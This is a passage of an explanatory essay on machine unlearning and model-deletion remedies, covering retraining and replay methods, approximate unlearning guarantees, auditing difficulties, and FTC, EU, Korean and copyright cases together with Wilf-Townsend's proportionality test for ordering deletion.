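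Another structural method is to record the training run and replay it without the deleted data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this on further training of an existing language model with 2.8 billion weights. The software logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the other settings, and saved copies of the model along the way. To delete records, it loaded a copy saved before the first of them was used and repeated the rest of the run with those records blanked out. When a random 5% of the records were deleted, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without them.

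But the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, for a reason similar to the one in the SISA example. If *m* deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the company must repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. Replay saves a lot of time only when the affected records all came late in training.

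### Approximate unlearning

Approximate machine unlearning changes a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A common technique for language models is to train the model a little further to raise its error on the data to be removed, while also training it on other examples to preserve its other abilities. This takes far less computation than full retraining, but it offers a weaker guarantee that the data's influence is gone, or no guarantee at all.

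The strongest available guarantee is statistical. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) uses a standard definition with two parameters, ε and δ, which compares unlearning with retraining without the data. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If both parameters are zero, nobody can tell unlearning from retraining. Larger values allow more of the data's influence to remain.

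Researchers have proved such guarantees mostly for models simpler than today's language models. According to *IDSISA* (2026), Koloskova and colleagues extended them to neural networks in general by fine-tuning with added noise, though the guarantee is still probabilistic. Most unlearning methods for language models come with no guarantee.

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued in December 2024 that unlearning does not do what the law requires. Their main complaint was that researchers had begun to use the word both for removing the influence of training data and for suppressing unwanted outputs. These aims differ because a model that never mentions a person's address may still contain it. They wrote that where a law calls for the removal of specific training data, methods without a structural guarantee "would likely not suffice".

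Later experiments mostly support them. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, blood type, social insurance number and Canadian postcode. They trained a language model to memorise these details from 6,400 questions and answers, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods. After one method, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97% of the supposedly removed postcodes.

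That figure is the worst case, for one kind of data and one method, and the researchers had deliberately made the model memorise the details. But they describe their recovery technique as simple and far from the best possible, so a method that passed their test could still fail a better test.

*Hubble* (2025) tested removal under conditions closer to how companies train models. Its developers inserted test passages into the original training data of a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained a model without the passages to show what successful removal would look like. Three unlearning methods moved the first model towards the second, but none made the first model match the second on the inserted passages while preserving its other abilities.

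### How an auditor could check

Tests of a model's answers can make unlearning look more successful than it was, as they did with the postcodes. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that the result can change when the tester asks the same questions in another language.

Tests can also miss genuine deletions. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to study deletions they knew were genuine because they had retrained without the example in question. A standard test based on the models' predictions missed many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when it was also given more of the model's internal signals. The researchers also proved that some tests can score a partial deletion as complete, which matters for an order covering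 thousands of people.

In a separate trial on a toy task involving coloured shapes, Luo and colleagues compared 20 methods, and only retraining from scratch worked for every item that might need to be deleted. Because the task is tiny, the result gives little indication of how badly the other methods would do on a large model, but it is a reason not to assume they would work there.

An auditor also has to deal with a company that would rather not delete much. In Lin and colleagues' model of this conflict, the accuracy a company loses through unlearning grows with the square of the share of data removed, so doubling the share quadruples the loss. A company is therefore most tempted to do too little when tainted data made up much of the training set, as it may have at Everalbum. Lin and colleagues also find that weak unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor may need fewer inspections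 as deletion requests grow. Their formula for accuracy loss comes from theory about simpler models, so its exact proportions may not hold for large neural networks.

It may be better to audit the procedure. As Abdullah X notes, a model's final weights cannot prove that a company never trained it on certain data, but records of the training run can show which data the company used and which steps it took. These records can be small; the logs for the 2.8-billion-weight model took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that a company carried out unlearning, which an outsider could check without seeing the model or the data. But such a proof covers only the model the company submits, not a second copy on another server.

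### Missing records, descendants and released weights

Many companies could not produce such records for models they have already built. Bogen and colleagues note that developers tend not to organise training data by source or by the user it concerns. Even with good records, someone has to decide what counts as a person's data, such as whether it includes a family photo with the person in the background. An order covering everything collected through one app avoids some of these questions, but the company must still know which models it trained on that data.

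Models fine-tuned from the affected model may also be a problem. Even if the fine-tuning data is clean, they start from weights that the tainted data helped set. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that retraining from an already trained model left many of the features learned earlier in place. To comply by retraining, a company therefore has to start from scratch or from a model that never used the tainted data.

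Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on an old one's outputs, is harder to classify. Achille and colleagues suggest a similar method as a legitimate "clean room," in which a model trained on the original data generates synthetic examples that differ from that data as much as possible, and the developer trains a new model only on those examples. In their test on flower pictures, the new model was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. This 2023 result may understate what companies can do now. A regulator could reasonably see the same procedure as a way to keep the benefit of improperly obtained data, and the wording of the Everalbum order does not settle the question.

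Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot destroy every copy. In April 2024, Microsoft released its language model WizardLM 2 under an open licence and soon took it down because it had not tested the model for toxic output. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had already downloaded and reshared the model, and that Microsoft could not withdraw the licence. The paper proposes licences that a developer could revoke if serious problems emerged. The developer would then have a legal claim against people who kept using the model, but would still have to find them. An FTC order against the developer would not bind those people, just as the order against Rite Aid did not bind the recipients of its images.

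### Whether unlearning would satisfy an order

Approximate unlearning would almost certainly not satisfy the orders the FTC has issued so far. The Everalbum order covers models "developed in whole or in part" from the data, and unlearning does not change how a model was developed, even if it works perfectly. It can also make matters worse, because many methods use the data to be removed as an input, so the company would be processing improperly obtained data again in order to keep a model.

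A company that retrained from scratch would be in a much better position, provided it also destroyed the old model. So would a company that had trained separate sub-models on data from different sources, since the remaining sub-models would never have used the tainted data. The second company might still have to argue that each sub-model counts as a separate model under the order.

The company's best argument for unlearning is that destroying a model achieves nothing if, after unlearning, the model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never used the data. This argument is a reason for the FTC to write a different order, but it does not help a company that has already agreed to "delete or destroy" the model. Wilf-Townsend's proposed test for deletion gives weight to such milder alternatives. Currently, no company with a large language model could easily show that its unlearning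 had met the standard of statistical indistinguishability.

If the FTC did want to allow unlearning, it would have to specify what the company must remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the wider pattern those examples represent. Everalbum's violation calls for untraining, because the problem was the use of particular people's photos. At Rite Aid, the harm came from false matches, which a face recognition system could keep making even after a company removed every trace of any given photo.

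## How far deletion should reach

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders. He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was improperly obtained, however little that data contributed to the model.

If it had been unlawful for OpenAI to train GPT-4 on Shakespeare's complete works, an order worded like Everalbum's would make the company destroy the whole model. Wilf-Townsend estimates that the works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which GPT-4 was reportedly trained. The model's ability to write code or translate owes them little or nothing. Under the same order, OpenAI would also have to destroy the model over a single unlawfully used blog post.

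The doctrine of disgorgement would not support such an order. A court that orders disgorgement takes the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must provide evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders so far may have been proportionate, since companies like Cambridge Analytica built specialised models largely from the data at issue. He worries more about later cases, especially private lawsuits. A plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a developer's most valuable asset and settle for far more than the claim was worth.

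The FTC has not always required full deletion. Its order against Ring excused deletion where it was "technically infeasible". In 2023, it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings, but let the company keep the models it had already trained on them. The order only barred Amazon from creating or improving models with recordings it was supposed to delete. These terms were negotiated, so they don't give courts a rule for later cases.

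### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge or agency start by estimating the model's value and how much of it comes from the tainted data. If that data accounts for most of the value, deletion is usually proportionate. If it doesn't, they consider how culpable the company was and compare the hardship of deletion with the harm of leaving the model in use, including the effects on other people. They also consider whether a milder order would work.

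He compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts prefer to order its removal, but they usually let it stand and make the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. They are much less lenient with a builder who knew.

Suppose Company A trained a face recognition model only on photos it had obtained by deceiving its users. All of the model's value depends on tainted data, so the first step of the test already favours deletion. Company A would have little basis for objecting that it was losing something it had built lawfully.

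Company B trained a language model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 10 billion, came from private messages that a supplier had collected unlawfully. That is more than 8,000 times the length of Shakespeare's works, so the violation is not trivial. But the model would probably do almost everything as well without the messages. If training cost $80 million, roughly what one estimate gives for GPT-4, their share of that cost by volume would be $80,000.

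Company B would probably keep its model if the supplier had assured it that people had consented, and if filters could stop the model from repeating the messages. It would still have to delete the messages and leave them out of its next model. It could lose the current model if it had known how the supplier got the messages, or if the model kept revealing private details despite the filters. Under the FTC's usual wording, both companies would lose their models.

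Wilf-Townsend concedes that milder orders requiring filters, further training or unlearning may reduce harmful outputs without eliminating them, and that a judge would have to supervise technical work while experts disagreed about it. Deletion may sometimes be the better remedy simply because it is easier to administer.

He also sees a reason for public agencies to be more careful than private plaintiffs. If Company A's users won a deletion order, the company could pay them not to enforce it, and would if the model was worth more to it than deletion was to them. The FTC could not easily accept money to let a company keep benefiting from a violation. An agency can therefore destroy a useful model when the people affected would rather have been paid.

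### What the tainted data is worth

In a Jotwell review, Kaminski objects to the test's first step, which requires the FTC to work out how much of a model's value comes from tainted data. Privacy harms are hard to price, and one of deletion's main advantages is that the FTC does not have to price anything. Requiring this step could remove that advantage.

It could be hard to determine how much of a model's value comes from improperly obtained data. Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on tainted photos and public ones. The model would be worth $9 million with either set alone and is worth $10 million with both. The company's expert points out that removing the tainted photos would lower the model's value by only $1 million, or 10%. The FTC's expert replies that the tainted photos alone would produce 90% of the value.

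A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages what each source adds over every order in which the company could have added them. The tainted photos add $9 million if they come first and $1 million if they come second, so their share is $5 million, or half. All three figures are defensible. With 20 sources instead of two, an exact calculation requires valuing every combination of sources, or more than a million models, so the experts would also argue about how to estimate each share.

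Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough idea of the share is often enough, and that courts already handle difficult valuations when they order disgorgement. A rough idea is enough for Companies A and B. His answer is less helpful in a case like Everalbum, where the company mixed its users' faces with public images, although he thinks the users' photos probably supplied much of the commercial value there.

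A better solution is to presume that a model should be deleted unless the company shows that only a small share of the training data was improperly obtained. The burden of proof would fall on the company because it has the training records and the FTC doesn't. This presumption would keep most of the advantage Kaminski wants to protect, and it would give developers a reason to record where their data came from.

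### Whether violations would pay

Some supporters of deletion want it to be harsh. Hutson and Winters, in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, argue that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should have to delete "significant portions" of their AI work, including datasets and models. Wilf-Townsend quotes their view that the threat of deletion would discourage "wanton data extractionism" and make companies more accountable for their datasets. Hutson and Winters also think it would help correct the imbalance of information and power between technology companies and the agencies that regulate them.

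The argument from deterrence depends on how often companies get caught. Suppose a company gains *G* from a violation and is caught with probability *p*. If the penalty takes away only *G*, the company can still expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G*, so the violation is profitable on average unless detection is certain. If the FTC catches one violator in four, the penalty has to be 4*G* for the company to expect no profit.

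Wilf-Townsend accepts that this can justify taking more than the gain, but not an unlimited multiple of it. If the private messages were worth $80,000 to Company B, destroying its $80 million model would be the right deterrent only if about one violator in 1,000 was caught. For Company A, deletion might be too weak, because it would keep whatever it had earned from the model before the order.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest case for deleting the model as well as the data. They argue that if a company can delete the data, pay a manageable penalty and keep the model, breaking the law becomes a rational strategy whenever it costs less than a licence. Even after deleting the original files, the company has still saved the licence fee and gained a head start on competitors that obtained their data lawfully.

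They also cite research that found a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality data. This finding weakens any estimate based on volume, including the $80,000 for Company B. If Company B's messages were consultations between doctors and patients, and it sold the model to clinics, that 0.1% of the text could account for much of the model's price.

But their argument does not justify deleting every model with some tainted data. They rely on *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, a 1940 Supreme Court case that, by their account, requires a wrongdoer to surrender profits "to the extent they are attributable" to the wrong. That is close to Wilf-Townsend's principle. A head start also shrinks with time, so a court could instead bar the company from using the model for as long as it would have taken to build one lawfully.

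Harsh remedies may also fall on the wrong companies. Tiffany Li, a law professor who has proposed making model deletion a right in privacy law, acknowledges that it "could harm smaller companies and potentially chill innovation" (quoted in Wilf-Townsend). A small company may have only one model and too little money to train another. The FTC's record gives this worry some support, since Everalbum had to delete its models while Facebook and YouTube kept theirs.

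One alternative is to make a company hand over its gain. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, propose that courts use the doctrine of unjust enrichment to take the profits social media companies make from recommending harmful content. Their examples include showing job advertisements only to men or only to women, and targeting people with content to which they are especially vulnerable. They argue that a company's gain is much easier to identify and measure than the harm to any particular person.

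Applying this remedy to tainted data would preserve useful models and could recover past earnings, which deletion leaves with the company. But a company that has paid for past use could keep using the model, and payment would not stop the model from exposing private information. The remedy also brings back the valuation problem, because someone has to decide how much of the profit came from the data. After *AMG*, the FTC cannot use Section 13(b) to obtain such payments, so the remedy is more useful to private plaintiffs.

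For copyright cases, Wilf-Townsend suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays each time its model produces something close enough to a protected work. He also cites Jeremy Straub's proposal to open models and data to the public instead of destroying them. That would end the company's exclusive advantage, but it would be a poor remedy for a privacy violation because it would spread any personal information the model had memorised.

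### Deleting a model because of its use

Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. Data-based deletion responds to how a company made its model, and is meant to take away a wrongful gain. Use-based deletion responds to the harm the model does, and is meant to remove a dangerous product from the market. According to Kaminski, Lee thinks the two remedies merely "share the same mechanics".

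Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about Lee's article, describe the Rite Aid case as expanding the remedy from unlawful data collection to unfair use. But the order still identified the models for deletion by the images used to develop them, so it could require the deletion of even an accurate model that a supplier had trained partly on Rite Aid's pictures.

Lee compares use-based deletion to a product recall. A regulator that orders a recall does not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong, only that the product has a pattern of dangerous defects in normal or foreseeable use. Recalls also vary in severity, from adding warning labels or making minor repairs to ending production and refunding buyers. Manufacturers often start them voluntarily, sometimes after a nudge from a regulator. The European Union's AI Act already allows authorities to order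 the withdrawal or recall of AI systems.

In the Rite Aid case, a regulator following this approach might have first required accuracy tests or a stricter threshold for alerts, then ended the system's use if false matches continued. Because the system produced thousands of false matches over eight years, the regulator could well have ended its use anyway.

Lee's distinction also applies to the two invented companies. If Company A's face recognition works accurately and harms nobody, there is nothing to recall, and the case for deletion rests entirely on how it got the photos. If Company B's model reveals people's medical histories, a regulator could require the company to repair or withdraw it even if Company B had obtained every message lawfully. Wilf-Townsend's test can reach the same result through the balance of hardships, but it starts with the share of the model's value that came from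 the messages, which is irrelevant in such a case.

Lee's practical objection applies to both kinds of deletion. Several companies usually contribute to an AI product. One may collect the data, another train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) on it, and many others adapt that model for their own customers. Deletion may barely affect the company that broke the law. The OkCupid case suggests this, because OkCupid supplied the photos but Clarifai had the models. If Company B had to destroy its model, the supplier could keep the money it had earned from the messages, while a hospital could lose software built on the model. Lee accepts deletion for egregious offences or very serious potential harm, but expects many cases to fall short of that.

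Contracts could pass some of the cost of deletion back to the wrongdoer. A developer that might lose its model has a reason to check its suppliers and to make them promise compensation if their data turns out to have been improperly obtained. This doesn't work if the supplier is bankrupt, and it does little for downstream customers, who would benefit more from a longer deadline. Everalbum had 90 days to comply, but an order against a widely used foundation model could give other companies more time to switch, while barring the developer from taking new customers.

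### Deletion outside the FTC

Texas sought model deletion in its lawsuit against Meta, but the $1.4 billion settlement that ended the case in July 2024 did not include it. No court therefore decided whether the state could have won that remedy.

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent its users' data to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers' risk of having too little money in their accounts to pay. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. This was data-based deletion, and it avoided one of the problems Lee describes because the order bound the company that had the model.

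Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, European regulators may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the opinion in December 2024. Any such order must be proportionate, a limit that Wilf-Townsend finds missing from the FTC's orders.

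Under the opinion, a developer can also keep a model by making it truly anonymous before putting it to use, so that nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data from it. EU data protection law then no longer applies to the model's use, even if the training was unlawful. An FTC order covering models developed "in part" from improperly obtained data has no such exception. The European approach protects people against disclosure, but it lets the developer keep the commercial gain that Slaughter and Chopra wanted to take away.

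Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order destruction but does not require it. A language model that can recite a protected book plausibly counts as an article for making infringing copies. Utsunomiya and colleagues go further and argue that the weights themselves are a copy, because they are stored permanently and a machine can recover the text from them, even if a filter normally blocks that text.

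Even a plaintiff who wins that argument has to persuade the judge to order destruction. Wilf-Townsend explains that courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. The plaintiff must show an irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. This standard is much closer to Wilf-Townsend's own test than to a "no bad bytes" rule.

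By February 2024, plaintiffs had asked for models to be destroyed in four of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies, according to a count Wilf-Townsend quotes. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the newspaper's share of the training data is presumably small, which would count against destruction. But many copyright owners may have similar claims against the same model. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that deletion might be justified if a developer had infringed copyright in a huge part of its training data, and he recommends group litigation so that a court can weigh such claims together.

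The class action *Bartz v. Anthropic* ended without the deletion of any models. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.
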